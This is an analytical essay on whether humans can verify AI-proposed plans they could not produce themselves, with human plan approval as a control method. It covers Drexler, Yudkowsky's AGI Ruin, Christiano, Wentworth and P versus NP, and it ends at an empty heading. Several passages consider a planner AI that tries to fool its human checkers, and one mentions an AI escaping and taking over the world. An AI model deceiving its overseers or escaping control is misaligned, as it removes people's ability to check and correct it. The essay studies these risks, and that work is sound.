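# The claim that any plan humans can verify is one they could already carry out unaided

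## Finding, checking and carrying out a plan

Some writers on AI risk hold that if people can check a plan, they could already have made it and carried it out unaided. The claim is about how much people can gain from AI systems that plan better than they do while keeping those systems under control.

One simple way to keep control of an AI is to let it propose plans but not act on them until people have read and approved them. Many programmers already use coding assistants this way, reading each change before they accept it. If the claim is true, people who approved only what they understood would get plans they could have carried out anyway, though perhaps sooner and with less effort. To get anything beyond their own abilities, they would have to approve plans they did not understand, and then their approval would protect no one. A system kept safe this way could therefore do nothing decisive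 about the dangers of AI itself, though it might still write decent code.

### The open agency model

In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), Eric Drexler describes a design along these lines for large undertakings. He contrasts it with a "unitary agent", a single system that has its own goals, plans in private and acts on its plans. In his design, people give a goal, as a prompt, to several generative models (the family that includes today's chatbots), and the models return a range of plans, most of which nobody will use. Other systems compare and criticise the plans. Once a plan is chosen, others carry it out in small steps with budgets and schedules, and a further group monitors the results so that the plan can change. His examples are building a factory, deploying a communication system and developing a drug, which need many skills over a long time. He thinks a single system would be enough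 for driving a car.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), a paper on getting AI systems to pursue what people want, describes the model as a set of parts that people can influence and oversee, unlike an agent whose decision-making they can't inspect.

Drexler's model divides the work into roles, and arbitrarily capable AI models could fill any or all of them. The planner, the AI system that proposes plans, may therefore be far better at planning than the people it works for. Drexler requires the plans to be readable and regards a poorly explained one as a good candidate for rejection. In the discussion under a follow-up article, *Role Architectures* (2023), he also accepted that models might exchange messages no human can read while they work on a proposal, provided the proposal is clear. This assumes that people can understand a plan without being able to follow how it was developed.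 If the claim is true, the approach fails where it matters most, because people cannot verify a plan they could not already carry out unaided.

Drexler's first text didn't make clear who chooses. It mentions "diverse, independent comparison and evaluation mechanisms", which one commenter took to mean real people ruling on each decision and another took to mean AI models estimating what people would prefer. *Role Architectures* settled the question by stating that "choice is a human function", with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain. Drexler kept this division in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), where people choose among plans and AI advisers point out problems and trade-offs. The claim applies to Drexler's model because people judge the plans.

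*Role Architectures* also requires less of the judges than one might expect, because no single proposal should carry high stakes and people can revise a plan after seeing how its first steps turn out. Much of the checking therefore happens while the plan is being carried out. This works much better for building a factory, where a bad foundation shows up before the roof goes on, than for an irreversible act, which is what the people who make the claim mostly have in mind.

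Parts of the design are now in common use. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that the most common pattern among systems combining several AI agents was "planner-executor", in which one agent breaks a task into steps and the others carry them out. The survey also grades systems by how much they may do without human approval. At the lowest level, they only make recommendations. Further up, they carry out parts of a job but need approval at critical points, and at the top they run the whole job with little or no human involvement. The claim is relevant at every level except the top, because people still approve things at the lower levels.

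### Three cases

A plan here is a description of actions, or a design or text to act on, that should bring about a stated result. Finding a plan means producing it, which the literature often calls "generating". Checking a plan, or "verifying" it, means establishing before anyone acts that it would do what people want and nothing unacceptable. Carrying it out means doing what it says with the people, money, time and consent available. Anyone who makes the claim infers that people who can check a plan can also find it and carry it out. Everyday cases show that people can have some of these abilities without the others.

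A hospital needs a duty roster for 200 nurses over four weeks. Each day, a nurse works the early, late or night shift or has the day off. The roster therefore has 5,600 entries with four options each, and the number of possible rosters has more than 3,300 digits. Every ward must have enough trained staff on every shift, nobody can go straight from a night shift to an early one, and everyone must get the leave they booked. Finding such a roster by hand can take days, because a swap that fixes one broken rule tends to break another. Checking a finished roster means going down the list of rules, which a spreadsheet can do in a second. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, makes the same point with sudoku puzzles. Carrying out the roster takes almost no extra effort, since the nurses already work there.

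Hospitals do make rosters by hand, so a defender of the claim might reply that the staff could have found this one too. Whether they could depends on how much time they are allowed, and they could not if the roster has to be up by tonight.

In a mass vaccination campaign, by contrast, the hard part is carrying out the plan. Suppose a country of 50 million people wants to give everyone two doses of a vaccine. Anyone can think of this plan, and checking it is not much harder, because the vaccine has already passed its trials and health services have run such campaigns before. But the plan requires 100 million injections. If one vaccinator gives 100 a day, finishing in 100 days takes 10,000 vaccinators working every day, plus cold storage, transport and the consent of nearly everybody. A government can know that the plan would work and still lack the staff to carry it out.

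A defender of the claim can again reply that a proper check would have caught the shortage of staff, so the plan was never sound for this government. That may be right. But if the government had 10,000 machines that could vaccinate, the same plan would pass the same check. The machines would add the power to carry out the plan without making it any harder to understand.

For a new drug, checking the plan is harder than finding it or carrying it out. A chemist can easily write down a new molecule, software can propose thousands, and a factory can often make the tablets without much trouble once the drug is approved. But nobody can tell by looking at a molecule whether it will help patients without harming them. That takes a trial, in which some people take the drug before anyone knows the answer, so checking the plan involves carrying out a small part of it.

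If the claim covers every plan, it is false, or true only on a very generous reading of "could". Its serious defenders apply it only to plans powerful enough to resolve the danger from AI, and they think such plans are much more like the drug than the roster.

### How strong a check?

"Checking" can mean at least three things, and a good deal of the disagreement comes from people using the word at different strengths.

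The weakest check is understanding each step. A chemist who reads the recipe for a new drug may understand every reaction without knowing what the drug does in the body. A stronger check is confirming that the plan meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must achieve. If the specification for the drug demands 99 percent purity and a certain effect on a certain enzyme, a laboratory can confirm both. The drug may still damage the liver, because the specification didn't cover liver damage. The strongest check is foreseeing all the plan's effects, including those nobody thought to ask about. For the drug, that would mean knowing before the first dose what it will do to every patient who takes it.

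Eliezer Yudkowsky, the claim's best-known defender, uses the strongest sense of "verify". In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he writes about plans whose effects people can "fully understand" before anyone executes them. People rarely check anything that thoroughly. A ward manager who approves the roster has confirmed that it follows the rules, but has not foreseen that three bad weekends in a row will make one of the nurses resign. A stronger check makes it more plausible that whoever can perform it could also have made the plan, but fewer plans can be checked that way. Far more plans are checkable in the middle sense, and the roster is already a counterexample for someone who has time to check it but not to draw it up.

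Yudkowsky sets the bar so high because he is thinking of a planner that may want to fool its judges, and of actions that allow no second attempt. Such a planner could hide something in whatever the specification leaves out, so confirming that the plan meets the specification would not reassure him much.

All three kinds of check examine the plan itself, but a judge might instead examine how the plan was produced. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* calls the first approach "output-focused" verification and the second "process-focused" verification. Someone with good grounds for trusting the planner could sensibly approve plans they could not check, much as patients take medicines on a doctor's word. This is consistent with the claim, which concerns people who have only the plan to go on. Carlsmith regards large parts of the alignment problem as a matter of coping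 when output-focused verification becomes less reliable.

### Pivotal acts, and who disagrees with whom

The plans at issue are "decisive" ones, which would accomplish what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an act strong enough to stop anyone from later destroying the world with AI. In a 2021 dialogue with Ngo, he estimated that even if much else went well, there would be a period of three months to two years in which only a few groups had dangerously powerful AI. Someone would have to perform the pivotal act before too many others caught up. His stock example is melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that AI systems run on, with tiny self-replicating machines. He does not recommend this and uses it only to indicate how much power he thinks is necessary. A cure for cancer would not be pivotal by that measure, because the next group could still build a dangerous system.

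In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano calls the notion of an AI-enabled pivotal act misguided, because AI could greatly reduce the danger without any single act being pivotal. He thinks the search for such acts leads to unrealistic stories about the future and about what AI companies should do.

Besides Drexler, four people come up again and again in this dispute. Yudkowsky holds that no pivotal plan from an AI is one that people could check and then safely use: if the act is beyond them today, the plan for it will rest on things the AI has worked out and they have not. Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, aimed a similar dilemma at Drexler's divided systems in 2022. Either the separate parts are too weak to matter, Soares wrote, or one of them contains so much general intelligence that the whole alignment problem is back inside it. (He was answering an imaginary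 Drexler, as he admitted, and warned that he might have the real one wrong.)

Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, considers Yudkowsky's view of checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because he thinks checking is much easier than finding in almost every field of research and development. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks Christiano is badly mistaken. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he expects that most of the things he has bought for his house, including his refrigerator, are worse than they need to be in ways he could not easily have noticed, and he expects the same of alignment work that people hand over to AI. His doubt differs slightly from Yudkowsky's, because the claim starts with a plan that people can check, whereas Wentworth thinks people can check far less than they suppose.

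## The argument that checkable plans give no new power

Different people have made parts of the argument for the claim, and they were not all asserting the same thing. One part comes from Yudkowsky, who told Ngo in a dialogue on 5 September 2021 that if a pivotal act did not require superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "we could go do that thing right now". But no such act that humans could do seemed to exist "so far as I can tell". He was talking about what people can do and did not mention what they can check.

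Checking came in with *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. In item 30, as MIRI now publishes it, Yudkowsky starts from pivotal acts that people cannot already perform. Any such act will depend on things the AI has figured out about the world and they have not. At the very least, the AI knows that a certain series of actions leads to the world people want, which is news to them. They will therefore be unable to work out all the results of those actions from their own knowledge. He concludes that there is no "pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and that people could use to save the world safely, but only after checking it. (AGI is artificial general intelligence. The item also has a comparison with a human who is trying to fool you, which matters for dishonest planners.)

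Item 30 is narrower than the claim that people could already have carried out any plan they can check. It covers only pivotal acts, so the nurses' roster is not a counterexample. It also uses checking in its strongest sense, as complete foresight. In *On AGI Ruin*, an item-by-item response to the essay, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that people can check some outputs they could not in practice have generated. He takes Yudkowsky to be asserting only that no combination of such outputs makes a pivotal act possible. He finds this highly plausible but is not convinced. Combinations matter because several modest plans that people can check one at a time might together achieve what none of them would alone.

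Yudkowsky's middle step is too weak to support his conclusion. Whenever people receive a new answer, they learn that something works which they did not know would work. A ward manager who gets a finished roster from a computer did not know that this arrangement of shifts would satisfy every rule, but can easily confirm that it does. A plan is uncheckable only if it depends on further facts that people lack and cannot confirm. Yudkowsky expects pivotal plans to depend on such facts, for reasons he gives in items 28, 29 and 36.

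The last part of the argument rests on the fact that nobody is already carrying out such a plan. In the comments on the 2021 dialogue, one reader suggested that an AI need not be very clever to propose a pivotal act, because anyone of average intelligence could think of firing a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth. Another replied that this plan would not work, and that if humans could come up with one that would, people would already be carrying it out, because "someone would have thought of it already". This second reader called the lack of any such effort grounds for "a substantial update", meaning strong evidence but not proof.

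### The argument in four sets

Joined together, the pieces make an argument with two premises, and a little set notation makes it easier to test. Among all possible plans, pick out four sets, which may overlap:

- F: plans that people would find in time without the AI planner
- C: plans that people can check
- D: plans that people can carry out
- W: plans that would be enough to end the danger from AI, if someone carried them out

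In the argument below, ⊆ means "lies inside", ∩ gives the plans that two sets share, and ∅ is the empty set.

- Premise 1: people would find in time, and can carry out, every plan they can check. C ⊆ F ∩ D.
- Premise 2: no plan that people would find in time and can carry out would be enough. F ∩ D ∩ W = ∅.
- Conclusion: no plan that people can check would be enough. C ∩ W = ∅.

The argument is valid. If some plan were both checkable and sufficient, then by premise 1 people would find it in time and could carry it out. It would then be findable, doable and sufficient, but by premise 2 no such plan exists.

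Anyone who thinks a checkable plan could end the danger must therefore reject a premise. Premise 1 is false if people can check a sufficient plan that they would not have found in time. It is also false if they can find and check a sufficient plan but lack the means to carry it out, as with the government that had too few vaccinators.

Researchers at Google DeepMind disagreed about item 30 along similar lines. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) collects anonymous comments from eight of them and lists the item among the most controversial. One disagreed with it, arguing that verification is easier than generation, or in other words that people can check plans they would not find. Another objected to the idea of a pivotal act, and so to Yudkowsky's view of which plans would be enough.

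A defender can protect premise 1 from rosters by applying it only to sufficient plans. The premise then becomes that people would find in time, and can carry out, every plan that is both checkable and sufficient (C ∩ W ⊆ F ∩ D). This is closer to item 30, and the conclusion still follows. But under premise 2, no sufficient plan is both findable and doable, so the narrower premise can be true only if no sufficient plan is checkable, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. A defender who adopts it therefore needs a separate reason to think that people cannot check sufficient plans.

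There may be such a reason, and the conclusion could be true even if both premises are false. Perhaps every sufficient plan involves biology or politics too complicated for anyone to foresee, or perhaps no plan would be enough, so that W is empty. A flaw in the four-set argument removes one reason for believing item 30 but doesn't affect these other possible reasons.

### Would a workable plan already be under way?

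The main support for Premise 2 is the idea that if people had a workable plan within reach, they would already be carrying it out. The reader who brought up the chip factories called this "an incredibly bad argument" because it would make all innovation impossible, since every invention was once something nobody was doing.

The other reader thought the comparison unfair because inventors build on earlier inventions, and no particular invention has to arrive by a particular date. People who want to perform a pivotal act, however, must reach a fixed goal with roughly the knowledge they have now, before someone builds dangerous AI. They would have to come up with world-saving plans often enough to produce one in time, and so far they have not.

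This is a fair answer to the objection, but it damages premise 1. If people fall short because their insights come too slowly, an AI that delivered the same insights sooner would supply just what they lack. People would have reached many of those insights by themselves twenty years later, and it would be odd if they could understand an idea then but could not follow an explanation of it now. The reader may be right that the AI would have to produce insights vastly faster than humans do, but people can check an idea no matter how fast it arrived, if they have time to read it.

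How strongly the absence of anyone carrying out a workable plan counts against there being one within human reach depends on how reliably people find such plans and act on them where others can see. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that you start by thinking there is a 50 percent chance that such a plan exists. If you also think there is a 90 percent chance that people would visibly be carrying it out by now if it existed, then seeing nobody do so should lower your estimate to about 9 percent. If you put that chance at only 20 percent, your estimate should fall only to about 44 percent.

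There are several reasons to doubt that they do so reliably. Mowshowitz would not write about a pivotal act that he thought would work, so he gives little weight to the failure of public discussion to produce one. He also thinks many failed attempts are surprisingly weak evidence that something is impossible, because the people who tried tend to share blind spots. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that even a consensus about the risk might lead to a "totally unproductive" response. And a plan that people will find next year, before the deadline, belongs in F even though nobody is working on it today.

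An effort to change the world may also be under way without looking like a single plan. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* recommends pursuing a pivotal outcome through a process spread over many institutions and states, which would change the world piece by piece. The essay doesn't predict that this will succeed, but anyone looking for one group performing one great act could easily overlook such a process.

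The strength of premise 2 also depends on how much a plan must achieve to count as sufficient. In the discussion of the chip factories, one answer was that people would rebuild them within a generation, or that better algorithms would make old chips good enough. The reader who had suggested the attack replied that if AI was otherwise going to kill everyone in six months to two years, a ten-year delay would give people five to twenty times as long to solve the alignment problem. Others in the discussion reserved the word "pivotal" for acts that suspend the development of dangerous AI indefinitely. Premise 2 is much easier to defend on their definition, because far fewer plans are sufficient.

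The DeepMind researchers also disagreed about this. One agreed with Yudkowsky that only a powerful system could perform a pivotal act, if the act had to prevent any other AGI from being created. Another thought people might find technical solutions that needed no AI. They said their disagreements depended partly on how powerful a plan has to be to save the world, and on whether global cooperation is so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work.

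### A plan that exists and is not happening

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, has since written a plan for getting that cooperation without the AGI. In November 2025 its Technical Governance Team published a draft agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would join later. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring above 10²². Governments would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, roughly $500,000 worth of hardware, into facilities open to inspection. They would also restrict research that makes dangerous AI easier to build. The agreement is meant to stop progress in both hardware and software. In item 4 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had warned that unless both stop everywhere, restraint by all the powerful actors only buys time.

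Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge that the agreement they propose in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be "technically sufficient" to forestall superintelligence if states implemented it today, though advances in AI could weaken it. They also write that the political will for it does not yet exist. If they are right on both counts, people have found a sufficient plan and are not carrying it out, so inaction does not show that nobody has thought of a plan that would work.

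Given the treaty, the argument loses either premise 1 or premise 2, depending on what it means to be able to carry out a plan. If people need the consent of everyone whose cooperation the plan requires, they cannot carry out the treaty at present, and premise 2 survives. But the treaty is then a problem for premise 1, because the people who drafted it can presumably check it about as well as anyone checks a treaty, yet they cannot carry it out. If instead states count as able to do whatever they would manage if they chose to, then people have found a sufficient plan that they can carry out, and premise 2 is false.

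A defender could insist on the strongest kind of check, which requires foreseeing every effect of a plan. Nobody can do that for a treaty, least of all one that permits states, as a last resort, to attack facilities where others are developing superintelligence. But nobody has ever been able to do it for any other treaty or law either, and people still pass laws all the time. A more promising reply is that the treaty would not be enough. MIRI itself expects the agreement to provide "breathing room", during which researchers would still have to learn how to design superhuman minds safely.

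The lack of consent may not last. MIRI points out that states often lack the will to adopt a policy until a crisis, a near miss or public pressure suddenly changes their minds. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. Later they would notify each other of large training runs in advance and jointly test ways of verifying limits, and then negotiate a binding agreement. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a treaty that major governments could implement if they recognised the danger.

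This is slightly at odds with item 7 of *AGI Ruin*. Yudkowsky explains there that people cannot solve the problem right now because they face opponents who are roughly on their level and do not want to be stopped. That is an obstacle to carrying out a plan, but he infers that people must resort to a system that can do things they could not figure out how to do themselves, as though the obstacle were a lack of ideas. The inference makes sense if only a better idea can defeat an opponent of equal strength. But an opponent can also change sides, and the treaty drafts rely on that happening.

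### The textbook from the future

Yudkowsky himself supplied a good test of premise 1. In the introduction to *AGI Ruin*, he imagines that we get a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that turned out to work. He thinks people could probably use it to build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but that they are not on course to succeed in time without it. On his account, then, people could use the textbook but would not write it in time.

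He takes his example from the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and passes the total through a simple function. For decades researchers mostly used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. Later they found that a much cruder function, ReLU, worked far better. ReLU is max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

ReLU's advantage over the sigmoid is easy to understand once someone has pointed it out. A network learns by sending an error signal backwards through its layers, and each layer multiplies the signal by the slope of its activation function. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so ten layers of sigmoids multiply the signal by at most (1/4)¹⁰, which is less than one millionth. The early layers then learn almost nothing unless large weights make up for the loss. ReLU's slope is exactly 1 for every positive input,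 so this part of the calculation does not shrink the signal. A researcher given the ReLU formula in 1990 could have checked it in a few days by training one network of each kind and comparing them, even though the field needed decades to find the idea.

If the ideas that would make AI safe are like ReLU, premise 1 is false for the plans that matter most. It is less clear that people could check the whole textbook. In the thought experiment, they can trust the book because they know it comes from the future, but a planner could write something that only resembled it. In an online exchange about item 30, one reader argued that a group of smart people could make sure such a text was right by studying it for months, and that even a superintelligence could not keep them fooled that long. Another was less sure, since everyone has at some point found an argument compelling and realised much later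 that it was wrong.

The first reader conceded that the strategy would fail in practice, because an AI able to write the textbook could probably also escape and take over the world. That would be an excellent reason not to build such an AI, but it doesn't affect whether people could check the book.

Even an honest textbook would be harder to check than ReLU. Its readers would not have the century or the unlimited attempts that went into writing it. They could test many of its ideas on weak systems, as one can with ReLU. But they would learn for certain whether a method controls a superintelligence only by running one, and Yudkowsky thinks a failure then would kill everybody. For that last step they would have to rely on understanding why the method works. Yudkowsky must think they could understand much of this, since he expects them to be able to build something from the book in six months.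 That is enough to show that people may understand and use a plan they could not have written in time, though their understanding would fall short of the complete foresight he demands in item 30.

### In principle, or before the deadline

The textbook passage also shows what Yudkowsky means by "could". He claims that people are not on course to solve these problems "in practice in time", on the first attempt that matters, and stresses that he is not calling anything impossible in principle. The four-set argument seems most convincing when a reader switches between these two senses of "could".

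On the first reading, "in principle" means that people have unlimited time. Premise 1 is then almost trivially true as far as finding plans goes. Anyone with a reliable way to check plans could write down every possible text, starting with the shortest, and check each one, which would eventually find every checkable plan. This method is useless, because an alphabet of 30 characters allows 30¹⁰⁰⁰ texts of 1,000 characters, a number with 1,478 digits. Premise 2 also loses its support, because the fact that nobody is carrying out a sufficient plan in 2026 doesn't show that people with unlimited time would fail to find one.

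If "could find" means "could find before a deadline", premise 2 becomes plausible, since people may well fail to find and carry out a sufficient plan in time. But there is no longer any reason to accept premise 1. The hospital that needs its roster by tonight can check a roster but can't make one by then, and researchers could have tested ReLU decades before they came up with it. The argument has to use "could find" in the same sense throughout, and no single sense makes both premises believable.

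Yudkowsky plainly means the deadline, so he cannot derive item 30 from the claim that people would find whatever they can check. He has to show that people cannot check the sufficient plans themselves within the time available. The deadline helps his case somewhat, because checking takes time too. A team that spent three months checking the textbook, then six months building what it described, would need nine months, but on his estimate the time for a pivotal act could run out after three.

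## Why checking an answer can be easier than finding it

The nurses' roster and ReLU are both cases where people could check an answer far faster than they could find it. Computer scientists describe such cases precisely with the idea of a certificate, which is extra information that lets someone confirm an answer quickly.

Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose someone at Facebook wants to find 300 users who are all friends with each other. On a network of three billion people, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. But if someone hands over a list of 300 names (the certificate), a computer only has to look up whether each of the 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 pairs are friends, which takes a fraction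 of a second.

P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is whether a network contains a group of mutual friends of a given size. Every question in P is also in NP, because a computer that can find the answer in polynomial time can ignore the certificate. According to the conjecture P ≠ NP, some questions in NP cannot be answered in polynomial time.

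Only "yes" answers are required to have certificates. A list of names proves that a group of 300 friends exists, but no known kind of short certificate works for every network that lacks such a group. Anyone can add up the distances on a salesman's route to confirm that it is under 2,000 kilometres, but nobody knows a quick way to confirm that no shorter route exists. This matters for plans because the claim that a plan will do no serious harm is also a claim that something doesn't exist.

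### The state of the conjecture

Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it by 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote his post. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog with Fortnow, has polled researchers on the question three times. According to *Guess Which Way?* (2024), 61 percent believed P ≠ NP in 2002, 83 percent in 2012 and 88 percent in 2019. In *And the winner is Harambe!* (2019), Gasarch put the 2019 figure at about 80 percent, but at 99 percent among respondents he judged to have thought about the problem a lot.

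In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), he says he believes it because many people have looked for a fast method for the hardest problems in NP without finding one, and because a fast method for any of these problems would solve everything else in NP too. He doesn't regard either reason as a proof.

Scott Aaronson, another complexity theorist, put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). He had lowered it from 97 to 95 percent when AI systems refuted a related conjecture in October, then raised it a point when they proved another, VP ≠ VNP, in November. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains that the proof does not settle P versus NP because it concerns computations that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary ones. Fortnow doesn't expect to see a proof of P ≠ NP in his lifetime. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors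 swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* that Aaronson now feels "in my bones" that one is not far off.

The case against premise 1 doesn't depend on whether P equals NP. P ≠ NP would mean that no fast method will ever exist for some problems, whereas premise 1 is false if people can check even one plan that they would not have found in time. A polynomial-time method can also be impractical. Trying every group of 300 among n users takes roughly n³⁰⁰ steps, which is technically polynomial. As Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity, P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that do well on the problems people care about.

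### Sixty yes-or-no choices

Suppose a town is redesigning its bus network and has 60 proposals to accept or reject. It also has 250 rules, each of which lists three decisions and requires the town to make at least one of them. One rule might require the town to keep route 4, close the north depot or start an evening service. This is an instance of 3-SAT, a famous problem in NP.

There are 2⁶⁰ ways to make 60 yes-or-no choices, or about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a billion a second would take about 36 years to try them all. A clerk who spends ten seconds on each rule can check one finished network in about 42 minutes, and a computer can do it in a moment. With ten more choices, the search would take 1,024 times as long, or about 37,000 years, but the clerk might need only a few more minutes.

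Trying every candidate would take 36 years, but there are faster methods. Programs called SAT solvers detect when a few choices already break a rule and skip every candidate that contains them. They would typically solve a puzzle of this size in well under a second, so a town that has one can find the network as well as check it. In other puzzles, a wrong candidate reveals much less about which others to skip. Suppose the 60 choices are the binary digits of a secret key. A key with 59 correct digits decrypts the message to the same sort of gibberish as one that is completely wrong, and for a good cipher the best known attacks are hardly better than trying every key. But anyone who has the right key can confirm it by decrypting the message and reading it.

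The exponential time hypothesis, which AI systems refuted in October 2026, limited how much any method for 3-SAT could improve on exhaustive search. It held that the time must grow at least as fast as 2ᶜⁿ, where n is the number of choices and c is some fixed number above zero. OpenAI published an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow notes that the algorithm gives nothing new for many other problems in NP, including the travelling salesman problem. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it still amounts to exhaustive search on every puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ choices and rules, and a puzzle that big wouldn't fit in any computer's memory.

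### What people gain from a planner that is usually wrong

People who can check plans reliably can use a planner that makes a lot of mistakes. Let p be the share of its proposals that are good, and let N be the average number of checks until the first good one. The checker always makes one check. With probability 1 − p the proposal is bad, and the checker can then expect to make N more. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p.

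Suppose an AI proposes bus networks and one in 50 satisfies every rule. The clerk will need 50 checks on average, or about 35 hours of work, and the chance of checking 150 proposals without finding a good one is about 5 percent. If just one network satisfies the rules and the proposals are random guesses, each has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of being right, and the clerk will never finish. The AI helps by raising that chance to 1 in 50, even though it is still wrong 98 percent of the time.

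More generally, let a be the time or money needed to produce a proposal, c the amount needed to check it, and G the amount needed to find an answer unaided. If a fraction p of proposals are good, using the planner takes less on average when (a + c)/p < G. Say a research group would need five years, or about 1,250 working days, to find a result, but can check a proposed result in five days. If proposals take almost no time to produce, the group saves time as long as more than one in 250 is good. For a new drug, the check is a clinical trial, which may cost more than all the work before it. The planner then has to be right much more often, or someone has to find a cheaper check that rules out most of the bad molecules first.

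All this depends on the check being reliable. If the clerk wrongly passes one in every hundred bad networks, about a third of the networks that pass will be bad, because the planner produces 49 bad ones for every good one. The proposals must also differ. A planner that makes the same mistake every time has a p of zero for that problem, however often people ask.

### Christiano's examples

Christiano argues from experience of research and development, not from complexity theory, that checking an answer is "much, much easier" than finding one. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he gives the example of an AI proposing a contribution to alignment research, which is very different from melting GPUs.

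Christiano at first gave no examples from other fields, so a reader asked for five or ten. He named several, and in most of them people can test the product as well as judge the design or argument behind it.

| Example | What people can test | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A paper in computer science or machine learning | Whether the results hold up when others repeat the experiments or inspect the code | Whether a new concept is important |
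| Software | Whether it works when they use it and run good tests | Whether the explanation of how it works makes sense |
| A theory in physics | Whether it fits the measurements | Whether a complicated experiment really supports it |
| A GPU or a quantum computer | Whether the finished machine computes correctly | Whether a design and a manufacturing process would work |
| A philosophy paper or an idea about alignment | Often very little | Almost everything |

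Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turned slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein used general relativity to calculate how fast it should turn, and the result matched the observations. Einstein, one of the best physicists in history, had taken years to develop the theory, but other physicists could confirm the match with a calculation and measurements they already had.

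Christiano was most confident about products that people can test. He thought it "completely clear" that testing a finished chip is easier than building one, if you can run experiments on it. He thought the same was almost certainly true of judging a chip's design, though he had less experience with that. He said it also seemed obvious to him that checking work in philosophy and alignment is easier than producing it, but that others had different intuitions and he wasn't sure how to argue with them.

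Checking the plans Yudkowsky has in mind depends mostly on judgement. A company can make one chip, test it and throw it away, but nobody can do a trial run of melting all the world's GPUs. Alignment research is somewhere in between, since people can try many ideas on weak systems first.

Even in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for an experiment, people can fail for years to spot an error. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before one of them found the mistake. A correct proof took until 1976, so the example doesn't show that checking is harder than finding. But it is a reason to be less confident that people will usually check correctly just because checking is "much, much easier".

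### Problems people choose because they can check them

Wentworth thinks the intuition that checking is easier than finding comes from a biased sample. People tend to think of solving equations or guessing passwords, which are problems in NP, so their answers are easy to check by definition. In his view, these examples show only that checking is easier than finding when checking is easy. He still thinks P ≠ NP is probably true, and gives P = NP a 10 to 15 percent chance. He also suspects that everyday experience is biased in the same way, because people prefer to pay others for work whose results they can check.

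His counterexample is about computer programs. Anyone who can program can write one that halts, meaning it eventually stops. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose a program H could correctly determine whether any program halts. A programmer could then write a program D that runs H on D's own text, then loops forever if H's answer is "halts" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". H is wrong about D either way, so H cannot exist.

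The difficulty also arises with programs less strange than D. A few lines of code can search for positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, where n is greater than 2, and stop if they find any. To be sure that this program never stops, mathematicians had to prove Fermat's last theorem, which took them more than 350 years.

But Wentworth is comparing two different tasks. The writer has to produce one program that halts and can choose an easy one, while the checker has to decide whether any given program halts. Another commenter pointed out that when both face the same yes-or-no question, checking can't be harder than answering, provided that people are free to choose what counts as a certificate, because any way of answering the question can also be used as the check. The number of steps a halting program takes is also a certificate of sorts. If the writer states that the program stops after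 5,000 steps, the checker can run it for that many and see.

Christiano's reply was that a checker doesn't have to decide every case. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If someone brings one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, you would need very precise instruments to be sure it qualifies, and probably an argument about what "tall" means. But you can ask them to make it taller. Similarly, if you ask for a program that halts and get one you can't judge, you can reject it and ask for another.

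Suppose a share p of proposals are good, and people can recognise a share r of those as good. If they reject everything else, they need 1/(pr) checks on average instead of 1/p. With p at 1/50 and r at 1/10, that is 500 checks, which is tedious but possible for a town that wants a bus network. If r is zero, they will never accept a proposal. In item 30, Yudkowsky in effect claims that r is zero for pivotal plans, so Christiano's reply works only if people can recognise some good pivotal plans.

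Wentworth wasn't convinced by the reply, mainly because someone who wants to fool the checker will look for proposals that seem easy to judge but aren't. He also thought people overestimate how well they check even ordinary work. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. If missing one meant a death sentence, almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review. Christiano answered that if making a mistake meant a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write papers either. Christiano is right that writing is harder than reviewing, but people about to approve an irreversible plan also need to know whether they can check it well enough.

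### Knowing what to look for

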